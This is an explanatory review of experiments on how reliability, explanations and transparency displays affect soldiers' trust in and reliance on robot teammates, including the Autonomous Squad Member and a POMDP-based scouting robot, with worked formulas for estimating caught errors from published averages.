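# Reliability, explanations and operator trust in autonomous military teammates

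## Reliability, trust and transparency: definitions and measures

Armed forces are developing robots, drones and software agents to work as soldiers' teammates. These machines may scout a street, carry a squad's supplies, plan a convoy's route or recommend which vehicle to send. Psychologists and computer scientists, many of them employed or funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, have run experiments on how a machine's record of being right or wrong changes people's trust in it, and whether it helps if the machine also gives its reasons.

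*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes an online game in which a simulated robot scans a building in a foreign town with its sensors and sends a message to the soldier behind it: "I have finished surveying the doctor's office. I think the place is safe." The soldier can put on protective gear before going in, which takes time, or go in without it and get hurt if the robot has missed a gunman or a chemical agent. The soldier cannot check the building first.

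In this scene the soldier is the *operator*, the person who works with, supervises or takes advice from the machine. The robot's *reliability* is the share of its decisions or recommendations that are correct, so a scout that is right about nine buildings in ten is 90% reliable. The operator's *compliance* is the share of the robot's recommendations that the operator follows. Every recommendation then ends in one of four ways:

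| | Operator follows it | Operator overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is right | Proper use | Disuse |
| Robot is wrong | Misuse | Correct rejection |

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out a grid of this kind for the Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, taking the terms misuse and disuse from earlier work by Parasuraman and Riley. Their grid has a fifth outcome, in which the operator replaces one wrong plan with another. That cannot happen when the only options are gear on and gear off.

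Misuse and disuse of automation have both occurred outside the laboratory. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) gives the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

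### Trust as attitude, reliance as behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The definition they found to be the most widely used, from the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. For a military machine, the two definitions mean nearly the same thing, which is that a person is willing to depend on the machine when something could go wrong.

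Reliance is what the person then does. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere. A soldier who trusts the scout may still put on protective gear because there is plenty of time, while one who distrusts it may go in unprotected because there is no time to put the gear on. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

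Researchers usually measure trust as an attitude with a questionnaire. Wang and colleagues adapted a scale from research on trust in organisations, which covers a partner's ability, benevolence and integrity. Participants answered it after each mission, and the researchers averaged the answers about ability into a score from 1 to 7. They measured behaviour as compliance, the share of all decisions that matched the robot's recommendation. Across participants, the two measures correlated at r = .431, so each accounts for a little under a fifth of the variation in the other (r² ≈ .19). The measures are related but not interchangeable, which readers can easily miss when papers report compliance as "behavioural trust".

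Some of the older literature uses *reliance* in a narrower sense, to mean taking no precautions when an alarm stays silent, and uses *compliance* to mean acting when it sounds. In this usage, a soldier who puts on gear after a "dangerous" call complies, and one who leaves the gear off after a "safe" call relies. Wang and colleagues count both as compliance. The distinction can matter because a robot with a faulty sensor may err in only one direction, and an operator could sensibly obey its warnings while doubting its all-clears.

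### Calibration

*Calibration* is the match between how far a person trusts or follows the machine and how reliable the machine is. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capability, and it tends to lead to misuse. Distrust is trust that falls short of that capability, and it tends to lead to disuse. Lee and See add two finer properties. *Resolution* is how much trust differs between a good machine and a poor one. If reliability drops from 95% to 60% and trust ratings hardly change, resolution is low. *Temporal specificity* is how closely trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the machine's capability. The soldier at the doctor's office needs this more than a sound opinion of the robot in general, because the soldier is deciding about this particular building.

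Questionnaires are poor at showing whether people's trust is calibrated to a robot's reliability. No point on a seven-point scale corresponds to 80% reliability, so an average rating of 5 doesn't show whether people trust the robot too much or too little. Compliance is at least a rate, so it can be compared directly with the robot's rate of correct decisions. In *Is It My looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018) treat a close match between the two as a sign that people have calibrated well.

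A match between an operator's compliance rate and the machine's reliability can mislead, because the accuracy of the final decisions depends on which recommendations the operator overrides. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten recommendations, seven right and three wrong, where a person follows exactly seven. If the person follows the seven right ones, every final decision is correct. If the person follows all three wrong ones and four of the right ones, only 40% of the final decisions are correct. Compliance is 70% in both cases, the same as the machine's reliability.

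### Transparency and the SAT model

An operator can learn about a machine by watching what happens or by being shown something of its workings. Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the machine does and how well), process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers built it). They also report, from research on trust between people, that trust based on several of these tends to be sturdier than trust based on one. Reliability informs the operator's view of performance and explanations inform the view of process, which is the main reason to expect explanations to add something to a good record.

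*Transparency* is how far the machine shows its aims, reasoning, expected outcomes and uncertainty. Chen, Procci and colleagues describe it as how well the interface lets an operator understand the machine's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model sorts what a machine can show into three levels. Chen (2021) summarizes each level as a question in a set of Army briefing slides, *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*. The messages below are invented examples for a scout that has just scanned a café.

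| SAT level | Operator's question | Example message |
|---|---|---|
| 1: current state and aims | What is going on, and what is the machine trying to do? | "Scan of the café complete. I recommend protective gear." |
| 2: reasoning | Why is it doing that? | "The chemical sensor found traces of a toxic agent by the door." |
| 3: projected outcomes | What should I expect to happen? | "Without gear, you have a 40% chance of injury inside." |

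The SAT model is based on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a scene, understands what they mean together and then projects what will happen next. Unlike Endsley's levels, the SAT levels do not have to build on one another. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, levels 1 and 3, to make a good enough decision.

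The messages can be icons instead of sentences. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad and has a display consisting largely of icons. At level 1, the display shows information such as the robot's location, resources and current goal. Level 2 adds the main motive behind the current action, such as saving time, and level 3 adds the predicted resource use and arrival time.

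The experiments often use two kinds of message that are easy to confuse. An *explanation* gives the grounds for a particular decision, as the sensor message about the café does. It belongs to level 2 of the SAT model and fits the definition of explainability in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which is support for understanding the logic, process, factors or reasoning behind a system's actions. A *confidence statement* gives the machine's own estimate that its assessment is right. Wang and colleagues' robots, for example, sent the message "I am 78% confident about this assessment," which gives no grounds for the assessment. The SAT model places uncertainty at level 3, which is slightly awkward because doubt about whether a gunman is in the room now is not a forecast.

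Wang and colleagues call both confidence percentages and sensor reports explanations, so a finding that "explanations" helped may rest entirely on percentages. With a percentage, an operator can follow a simple rule, such as putting on the gear whenever the figure falls below 75%. The rule works as long as the robot's confidence is lower when it is wrong. Reports from each sensor take longer to read, and the operator has to weigh them, but they can reveal that the camera is broken. Transparency ratings, like trust ratings, measure impressions. Wang and colleagues noted in 2016 that participants who saw only percentages also felt they understood how the robot made its decisions, though the percentages revealed none of its inner workings.

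### Counting caught errors from published averages

Researchers who study AI advice now use the term *appropriate reliance* to mean following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that both are necessary, and notes that some studies measure neither and report only whether a person and machine together decide better than the person alone. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance with objective data, but little agreement on how to measure it.

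Ten of the 22 used a pair of measures that date from 2023. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct machine advice in which the person switched to the advice. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong machine advice in which the person kept their answer. Both require the person to answer once before seeing the advice. The soldier outside the doctor's office has no first answer, because he or she first learns what is inside from the robot's message. Most of the military experiments report only averages of compliance and correct decisions.

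If the choice is two-way, those averages determine how often each of the four outcomes in the grid occurs. Let *a* be the robot's reliability, *c* compliance and *q* the share of the operator's final decisions that are correct. Let *x* be the share of all decisions in which the robot is wrong and the operator overrides it, and *y* the share in which the robot is right and the operator overrides it.

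1. Every override falls under either *x* or *y*, and overrides make up whatever compliance leaves over. So x + y = 1 − c.
2. An operator who followed every recommendation would be correct exactly as often as the robot, a share *a* of the time. Each caught error adds a correct decision to that total and each needless override removes one. So q = a + x − y, or x − y = q − a.

Adding the two equations removes *y* and gives

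**x = (q − a + 1 − c) / 2**

and then y = (1 − c) − x. Schoeffer and colleagues give a system of four equations that has the same solution.

Suppose a robot scout makes 100 recommendations and 90 are correct (a = 0.90). An operator follows 88 of them (c = 0.88) and makes 92 correct decisions (q = 0.92). Then x = (0.92 − 0.90 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.07 and y = 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05, so the operator catches seven of the robot's ten errors, follows the other three, and rejects five correct recommendations. A second operator also makes 92 correct decisions but follows 98 recommendations. Here x = (0.02 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.02 and y = 0, so this operator rejects no correct recommendations but follows eight of the ten errors. Counting only correct decisions would hide this difference. If each error followed is a missed gunman who causes one casualty, the second operator's decisions lead to five more casualties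 than the first's.

A useful benchmark is an operator who cannot tell the robot's correct decisions from its errors and overrides at random. With compliance of 88%, that operator would override 12% of the robot's ten errors, or about one, and would be correct only about 80% of the time. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that such an operator can never do better on average than the machine alone. Overriding improves accuracy only when the operator has some ability to pick out the errors, which explanations are meant to provide.

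The formula is linear, so it works for a group's averages as well as for one person. If a paper gives *q* and *c* to the nearest whole percent, and *a* is exact, *x* is accurate to within half a percentage point. Results for a robot that never errs can show whether a study scored its decisions in the way the formula assumes, because *x* must then be zero and compliance must equal correct decisions. In the 2016 data of Wang and colleagues, the two figures match to the decimal for every version of the robot that never errs.

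The formula does not show how much individuals differed, so it cannot be used to tell whether a gap between two groups is statistically significant. An objection that the inventors of the 2023 measures raised against simpler counts also applies to it. An operator may follow a right recommendation after weighing it, or merely because operator and machine happened to agree from the start, and the averages are the same in both cases. The objection probably has less force for the scouting robot, whose operator has almost no basis for an independent view, than for tasks in which people can study the evidence themselves.

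### Why a rise in trust can be bad news

Good transparency should produce low trust in a poor machine, moderate trust in a middling one and high trust in a perfect one. If the display lets an operator see that a machine is unreliable, trust ought to fall. Chen, Procci and colleagues, who devised the SAT model, warned at the outset: "It is not expected that trust will increase with transparency." An increase in reported trust therefore does not always mean that the design succeeded.

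Later evidence supports the warning. Chen's 2021 slides report that operators' trust does tend to rise with transparency, but that reliability may matter more and that level 3 projections may lead people to over-trust an unreliable machine. In *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a separate group, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), had people clear a table with a robot whose planning software took their trust into account, 201 of them in simulation and 20 with a real robot. The software improved the team's performance, but the results also suggested that maximizing trust may not improve it.

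A robot that is wrong one time in six but reports low confidence on those occasions is a better partner than one that is wrong equally often without warning, so an operator's higher trust in it can be justified. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues make this argument about machines that reveal their uncertainty, saying that people come to trust the machine to detect its own limits. A trust rating alone does not show whether this has happened or whether a fluent message has merely made a poor robot more persuasive.

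Behavioural data can show whether an explanation helps people tell good advice from bad, if the study reports enough of it. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two explanations added to a system that is right 70% of the time. Without them, people follow half of the recommendations and make the correct decision 50% of the time. Each explanation raises that accuracy to 60%, but one cuts compliance to 30% and the other raises it to 90%. These figures imply that people given the first explanation catch every one of the system's errors but reject more than half of its good advice. People given the second catch none of the errors, yet that explanation would very likely score higher on a trust questionnaire.

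## The Autonomous Squad Member: how robot errors lower trust

The US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida tested the SAT model on the Autonomous Squad Member (ASM), the supply-carrying robot with the icon display. The Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored the experiments through its Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative. The early experiments varied only what the display showed. The final one also varied whether the robot made mistakes, and those mistakes affected people's trust more than the extra reasoning shown on the display did.

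Participants saw the robot only in simulation. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) explains that the designers kept the display sparse because an infantry squad in combat has to react immediately and only has time to glance at it.

### Studies of the display

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 college students watched the robot move along a fixed route on a map and answered questions about it. Each student saw one of three displays. The simplest had four icons for the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications, coloured green, yellow or red. The second also marked zones where shelling, jamming or rough ground threatened the robot, and zones where fire support, clear signals or smooth ground would help it. The third added a forecast of the robot's resources at the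 end of the route and used opacity to show which zones were uncertain.

After the session, the students rated their trust in four of the robot's functions separately. Higher scores mean more trust.

| Robot's function | Status only | Status and zones | Status, zones and forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering and filtering information | 1.93 | 2.97 | 2.25 |
| Integrating and displaying information | 1.84 | 2.94 | 2.48 |
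| Suggesting or making decisions | 1.40 | 2.35 | 1.68 |
| Executing actions | 1.65 | 2.59 | 2.60 |

The students who saw only the robot's status trusted it least on every function. Adding the forecast and the uncertainty did not raise trust further, and average trust was lower with them for three of the functions. However, each group had only 15 students, and the other trust measures gave weaker results. On a questionnaire answered before and after the session, average trust rose from 57.2 to 60.7 with the middle display and fell slightly with the other two. The difference between the groups was just significant (p = .045), but no comparison between individual displays was. On another before-and-after scale, changes in trust did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = .677).

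The students' knowledge of the situation is also hard to compare across the displays. When asked why the robot's resources had fallen, students who saw only its status scored 31%, compared with 86% and 79% in the other two groups, but the status-only display did not contain the answer. Boyce and colleagues considered the question unfair to the status-only group and left it out when comparing all three groups.

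*Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) reported larger gains. The study compared four interfaces based on the levels of the SAT model, with 60 people watching the robot while also looking for threats in a virtual environment. People trusted the robot more and had better situation awareness with interfaces that covered higher levels, and they reported no difference in workload. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) also compared four displays and found that trust and situation awareness were highest when the display showed planned actions, the reasons for them and predicted outcomes. The Army counts only three studies in the whole project, so the two papers may describe the same experiment.

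The extra icons did take some effort to read. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, includes an ASM study that tracked participants' eyes. Participants fixed their gaze on the display for longer when it showed the robot's motives, predictions and uncertainty. Workload questionnaires can miss this effort, which could matter to a soldier who has to keep watching the street.

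None of these studies varied the robot's reliability, so they can't show whether a fuller display helps people trust a reliable robot and doubt an unreliable one. Barnes and colleagues still list the 2016 study among experiments in which transparency reduced misuse and disuse. Participants in that study only watched the robot and had no recommendations to follow or reject, so the evidence for that claim must come from the other experiments on the list.

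### The final study

In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) varied the robot's transparency and its reliability. In their 2 × 2 within-subject design, each participant watched the robot under all four combinations of errors or no errors and more or less information about its reasoning.

Participants watched a simulated squad of soldiers and the robot cross a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events along the way. The robot usually did too, but in the unreliable conditions it occasionally misread the situation and took the wrong action. Participants had to monitor the squad, evaluate the robot and look out for targets in the surroundings. The robot's errors were probably fairly easy to spot, because the soldiers' behaviour showed the right response.

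The robot always showed its actions, the reasons for them and the outcome it expected, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), a public account of the experiment. In the more transparent conditions, it also showed the logic underlying its decisions. The experiment therefore compared a fairly full explanation with a fuller one, and it can't show how giving no explanation would affect trust.

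Errors lowered people's trust in the robot, their predictions of its future reliability and their confidence in those predictions. The fuller explanation did not prevent this. The paper says that reliability may have a stronger influence than transparency on how people see the robot, while the Army's account calls reliability "the ultimate determining factor" in these judgements. The paper's more cautious wording fits the design better, because the difference between a robot that errs and one that doesn't is large and easy to see, whereas the two levels of transparency differed only in how deep the explanation went. Comparing no explanation with a full one might have shown a larger effect of transparency.

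Neither reliability nor transparency affected workload, situation awareness or target detection. Selkowitz and colleagues did find gains in situation awareness, but their simplest interfaces left out reasoning and predictions, while even the less transparent robot in the final study supplied both. The most useful information may therefore already have been on the screen in the final study. Finding targets was a separate task, so the result for target detection is weak evidence on whether explanations help people to work with a robot. It is better evidence on whether the extra information distracted people, and there was no sign that it did.

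Participants also could not overrule the robot, and its mistakes did not put them at risk, so the experiment measured trust as an opinion and could not measure compliance. A review by van de Merwe and colleagues put the ASM experiments in a group where people only monitor the machine. It found promising effects of transparency on situation awareness and performance in the other two groups, where people respond to a machine's proposals or supervise it and step in when necessary. An explanation of the robot's logic may be more useful to someone who has to decide whether to act on it.

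The fuller explanation did raise trust in one area, the robot's collecting or filtering of information, which matches one of the four functions in the 2015 questionnaire. Julia Wright, who led the final study, suggested that in-depth information may offset some effects of unreliable automation on particular tasks. One possible reason is that the robot's errors came from misunderstanding events. Showing its logic could have reassured people that it had gathered the right information, even if they doubted what it did next.

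This exception needs to be replicated before anyone designs a display around it. In 2015, the gap in trust between the status-only and middle displays was about the same for all four functions (0.94 to 1.10 points), so the earlier data gave no reason to expect an effect on information gathering alone. If the researchers tested each function separately, one positive result could also be due to chance. A general rise in trust also would not show that operators were better at matching their trust to the robot's reliability.

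### Recovery after an error

After people saw the robot make an error, they continued to rate its reliability lower even when it made no more errors. Their ratings slowly improved while it made none, but for the rest of the trials they remained less confident in their ratings than people who had never seen an error.

That comparison, from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's account, is slightly puzzling because everyone in a within-subject design eventually sees the unreliable robot make errors. The comparison may be between people who had already seen that robot and people who had not seen it yet. If so, doubts about one robot may have carried over to the next, and the order in which people saw the robots would matter.

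Slow recovery is not necessarily an overreaction. Suppose an observer starts with no idea how reliable a robot is and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the robot then handles *k* of *n* events correctly, probability theory gives the observer's best estimate of its reliability as

**p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)**

The uncertainty in that estimate, measured as a standard deviation, is the square root of p(1 − p) / (n + 3). The table compares a robot that makes one error in its first ten events with a robot that makes none.

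| What the observer has seen | Estimated reliability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 events, no errors | 92% | 8 points |
| 10 events, one error | 83% | 10 points |
| 20 events, no errors | 95% | 4 points |
| 20 events, one error | 91% | 6 points |

After ten more events without an error, the observer's estimate for the robot that erred has risen from 83% to 91%, but it is still lower and less certain than the estimate for the robot with a perfect record. The experiment found both differences in the same direction, so it shows that errors have a lasting effect, but not that the effect is irrational.

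Real people are unlikely to count this carefully. In a virtual-reality experiment published in 2024, participants judged how reliable a robot was before they had seen enough to justify much confidence. To find out whether people overreact to an error, researchers need to compare people's estimates with the robot's actual success rate. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a task that suits this comparison, in which people watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects and predicted whether it would succeed. The study was designed to compare kinds of failure, such as slips and freezing, and to track recovery when the robot makes no attempt to repair the relationship, such as the apologies other researchers have tested.

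Trust can also recover while a robot is still making mistakes. *Do Mistakes Matter?*, a 2024 comparison of age groups, includes an experiment with a robot that helps people bathe. Ratings of its reliability, competence and understandability fell when it started making deliberate errors, then returned almost to their starting level although the errors continued. The researchers did not know why, but suggested that people may have seen these errors as less serious than those of a feeding robot in the same study. People watching the squad robot may have seen its errors as more serious than the bathing robot's, or had less chance to get used to them.

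Expectations also affect how people's trust responds to errors. In *Robot Errors in Proximate HRI*, researchers led 35 people to expect either a highly capable robot or a limited one, then had them hang up a banner with a real mobile robot. Those with low expectations regained more trust after the robot's first error. By the end, they rated its reliability higher than they had before working with it, while those with high expectations rated it lower. If an army tells its soldiers that a robot is nearly infallible, its first mistake may therefore do more damage to their trust.

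### Early failures and changing reliability

An early error can lower trust more than a late one because people have seen few successes to weigh against it. In the calculation above, a robot that fails at its first event gets an estimate of 33%, while one that fails after 19 successes gets 91%. If the first robot then succeeds at its next 19 events, its estimate also reaches 91%, but the operator will have doubted it for much longer.

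Desai and colleagues studied this problem with a remotely operated robot, measuring trust both during and after the run. Early drops in reliability sharply lowered the trust people reported at the time. Measuring trust only afterwards could miss this, because a person might distrust the robot for most of a mission but trust it by the end.

An experiment at Dalhousie University in Canada tested what happens when a machine gets steadily better or worse. The 98 participants, mostly students, judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, with help from an automated adviser. The task was hard because the proportions were 51 to 49 and the image appeared for only 1.2 seconds. Each person made 300 judgements in six blocks of 50. For one group, the adviser's reliability rose by ten percentage points per block, from 50% to 100%. For the other, it fell from 100% to 50%. Both groups'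 advisers were therefore right 75% of the time overall.

Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every ten judgements. Trust started high and then fell in the group whose adviser got worse, but it also fell in the group whose adviser started poorly and became perfectly reliable. The two groups' trust changed differently over time (p = .006), so the order of good and poor performance did matter. In a second experiment, the adviser improved from 70% to 100% reliability, and trust rose.

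The researchers concluded that people should start using automation only once it is sufficiently reliable. For a squad robot that improves with training or software updates, this would mean keeping it away from soldiers until it is fairly good. However, the first experiment started from an extreme case, an adviser that was right only half the time on a choice between two colours, which is no better than a coin toss. The ASM made only occasional errors.

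The Dalhousie result is also harder to apply because participants never learned whether the adviser had been right, and the images were so difficult that they often could not tell for themselves. They may have failed to notice the improvement partly because they lacked evidence, rather than because of lasting distrust. People watching the ASM could compare its actions with the soldiers', and their trust did recover somewhat. Regular feedback might help an improving machine regain trust in the same way.

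Small drops in reliability may not lower trust much. Yu and colleagues reported in 2017 that after people had used a perfect system for 30 trials, their trust fell steadily when its reliability dropped to 70%, but not when it dropped to 80% or 90%. This seems to conflict with the lasting effect of the ASM's occasional errors. However, the experiments used different tasks, and seeing a robot make a mistake beside soldiers who are acting correctly may lower trust more than seeing a wrong recommendation on a screen.

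### Errors and human-like qualities

Participants in the final ASM study also rated the unreliable robot as less animate, likable, intelligent and safe than the reliable one. The lower ratings for intelligence and safety make sense, since a robot that misreads events may well be less intelligent and more dangerous. It is less clear why errors would make it seem less alive or likable. Participants may have formed a general impression of the robot that affected all their answers, in which case the four lower ratings are weaker evidence than four independent findings would be.

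These qualities correspond to four of the five scales in the Godspeed questionnaire, which researchers often use to measure how people see robots. The fifth scale, anthropomorphism, measures how human-like or machine-like a robot seems, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory does not list it among the ratings that fell. The lower animacy score does not show that anthropomorphism fell too, because a robot can seem lively, as an animal does, without seeming human.

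Transparency may counteract some of these impressions. Chen's 2021 review of research based on the SAT model reports that people tend to see a machine as more human-like and more intelligent when it shows more of its reasoning. A detailed explanation could therefore make a robot seem more intelligent without making it more accurate, and its errors would then be more surprising.

When US Military Academy cadets took a four-legged robot on field training, the ones who found it more likable, animate, intelligent and safe also tended to trust it more. That correlation does not show whether the impressions led to the trust or the reverse. The ASM researchers controlled the robot's errors, so they could show that errors lowered both trust and these impressions. They did not test whether making a robot more likable, for instance by changing its appearance, would protect trust when it fails. Barnes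 and colleagues doubt that human-like features have lasting benefits, and argue that operators respond more to how reliable and transparent they think a machine is.

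## A scouting robot that is always right: explanations made no difference

Unlike the Autonomous Squad Member, the robot scout in the online game gives advice that the operator must follow or reject at every building, so researchers can measure whether explanations change people's decisions as well as their ratings. Wang and colleagues reported the results in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* and in a companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016). Some explanations greatly improved both trust and decisions when the robot made mistakes, but no explanation had a statistically significant effect on any outcome in either paper when the robot was always right.

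### The task

Each participant completed three eight-building missions with the same robot. The protective gear neutralized any threat but took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. A participant who met a threat without it died in the game, and the team had to search the whole town again. Missions had a time limit, so wearing the gear everywhere was safe but left less time for searching.

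Wang, Pynadath and colleagues explain why they designed the game this way in *Intelligent Agents for Virtual Simulation of Human-Robot Interaction* (2015). Earlier research had found that people will obey even an incompetent robot when little is at stake, so bad advice had to have consequences for the player. The designers chose not to colour each building red or green on the map or display the raw sensor readings, so that the player would depend on the robot's messages. In *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), another group modelled a simulated search mission on the game.

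The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who earned $10 for a session of up to 90 minutes. Only one was on active military service. They found out whether the robot had been right when they entered a building, so they could judge its reliability as they went.

### How the robot reaches a recommendation

The robot's software uses a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when some facts are hidden. "Partially observable" means the sensors provide only clues about what is inside a building. "Markov" means what happens next depends only on the present situation and the chosen action.

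The software keeps a probability for each hidden fact, known as a *belief*, and updates it after every sensor reading. For a gunman, the update is

**new belief = (b × p) / (b × p + (1 − b) × r)**

where *b* is the old belief that a gunman is inside, *p* is the chance of this reading if there is one, and *r* is the chance of the same reading if there is not.

In an example with invented numbers, the software starts with a 50% probability that a gunman is inside. The camera misses 30% of gunmen and never raises a false alarm. If the camera detects nobody, the probability falls to (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1), or about 23%.

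The software then weighs this belief against the team's goals. If putting on the gear takes one minute and a death counts as ten minutes lost, going in unprotected loses 2.3 minutes on average, so the robot recommends the gear. If the microphone then picks up friendly conversation, which is four times as likely when no gunman is present, the belief falls to about 7% and the expected loss to 0.7 minutes, so the robot declares the building safe.

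Each part of the model can supply a different kind of message. The researchers wrote template sentences, and the software fills them in from its current calculations.

| Part of the model | What it contains | Message it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The recommendations open to the robot | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
| State | The facts about the world, which the robot holds as beliefs | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." |
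| Transition probabilities | How likely each outcome is after an action | A 33% chance of injury without gear |
| Observations | The latest sensor readings | "My sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." |
| Observation function | How accurate each sensor is | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." |
| Reward | The value of safety, speed and a finished search | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." |

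The experiment did not test all of these. For example, no version of the robot reported how often its camera failed, although this was directly relevant to the fault the researchers gave it.

### Eight robots and two rounds of data

Wang and colleagues created eight versions of the robot by combining two levels of reliability with four kinds of message. One robot was always right. The other had a camera that could not detect gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe, but it never declared a safe building dangerous. *Trust Calibration* gives its error rate as 16.7%, or four buildings in 24, while *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) describes it as 80% accurate. The 2023 paper adds that the sensor readings were scripted, so differences in results between people with the same robot came from their own decisions.

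The four kinds of message were:

- **No explanation.** The robot only declared the building safe or dangerous.
- **Two sensors.** It added the readings from its chemical sensor and camera, the likely danger of going in unprotected and the time cost of the gear.
- **Three sensors.** It reported the chemical sensor, the camera and the microphone, without the comments on danger and time.
- **Confidence statement.** It added its percentage confidence in the assessment.

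The data came from two rounds. *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015) reported the first as a pilot study, in which 121 people received either no explanation or the two-sensor message. That message did not improve decisions, so the researchers added the other two messages in a second round, which included 81 people after exclusions.

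The companion paper analyses all 202 participants. The group sizes in *Trust Calibration* add up to 142, the number left after removing the 60 people who received two-sensor messages, and almost all of its averages for the remaining groups are identical to the companion paper's. The two papers therefore report the same experiment, so neither is an independent replication of the other.

*Trust Calibration* also appears to have swapped two rows in its list of group sizes. It gives 30, 21 and 23 people for the perfect robot and 31, 18 and 19 for the faulty one, but *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2017), a later analysis of the faulty-robot participants, gives 30, 21 and 23 for the faulty robot. The mission results also suggest a swap. The published success rate for the perfect robot without explanations is 77.4%, which matches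 72 successes in 93 missions, or three missions each for 31 people. Thirty people would attempt 90 missions, and no whole number of successes out of 90 gives that percentage.

The table uses the corrected sizes. Understanding is how well people felt they understood the robot's decisions, rated on the same 1-to-7 scale as trust.

| Robot and message | People | Trust | Understanding | Compliance | Missions completed | Correct decisions |
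|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, no explanation | 30 | 4.31 | 3.66 | 74.2% | 52.2% | 71.9% |
| Faulty, two sensors | 31 | 4.28 | 4.46 | 77.0% | 43.0% | 74.0% |
| Faulty, three sensors | 21 | 6.07 | 5.71 | 81.5% | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| Faulty, confidence | 23 | 6.15 | 5.51 | 84.6% | 97.1% | 91.9% |
| Perfect, no explanation | 31 | 6.39 | 5.82 | 93.4% | 77.4% | 93.4% |
| Perfect, two sensors | 29 | ≈6.7 | ≈6.3 | ≈95% | ≈76% | ≈95% |
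| Perfect, three sensors | 18 | 6.57 | 6.27 | 93.0% | 91.7% | 93.0% |
| Perfect, confidence | 19 | 6.18 | 5.53 | 87.8% | 94.7% | 87.8% |

The approximate figures are calculations from the companion paper, which gives the two-sensor averages for the faulty robot and for both robots together.

### Why the microphone mattered

The two-sensor message failed with the faulty robot because it did not show which recommendations were wrong. Whether a building was empty or had a gunman inside, the chemical sensor found nothing and the broken camera detected nobody, so the message was the same. A participant could work out that the camera was broken and still not know whether to put on the gear in a particular building. The cautious solution was to wear it every time, but time pressure discouraged that.

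In the pilot, the two-sensor message made people feel they understood the faulty robot better. Their average rating was 5.0, compared with 4.2 without an explanation (p = .03), but their decisions were no better.

With the third sensor, the message could contain a contradiction. If the camera detected nobody but the microphone picked up a suspicious conversation, the participant had a reason to put on the gear even though the robot had declared the building safe. Confidence statements gave a similar warning in a single number, because conflicting readings lowered the robot's confidence when it was wrong. Both kinds of message significantly improved trust, understanding, mission success and correct decisions compared with no explanation, and they did not differ significantly from each other.

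The formula for caught errors shows how people's decisions changed. The percentages below are estimates from the published averages, assuming the robot was wrong 16.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues did not report these percentages.

| Message from the faulty robot | Errors caught | Errors a random overrider would catch | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 43% | 26% | 22% |
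| Two sensors | 41% | 23% | 19% |
| Three sensors | 67% | 19% | 9% |
| Confidence | 72% | 15% | 4% |

People who received confidence statements caught far more errors and rejected far fewer correct recommendations than people who received no explanation. Most of this improvement doesn't show up in compliance, because catching errors lowers compliance while accepting correct recommendations raises it. Explanations had no significant effect on compliance with the faulty robot.

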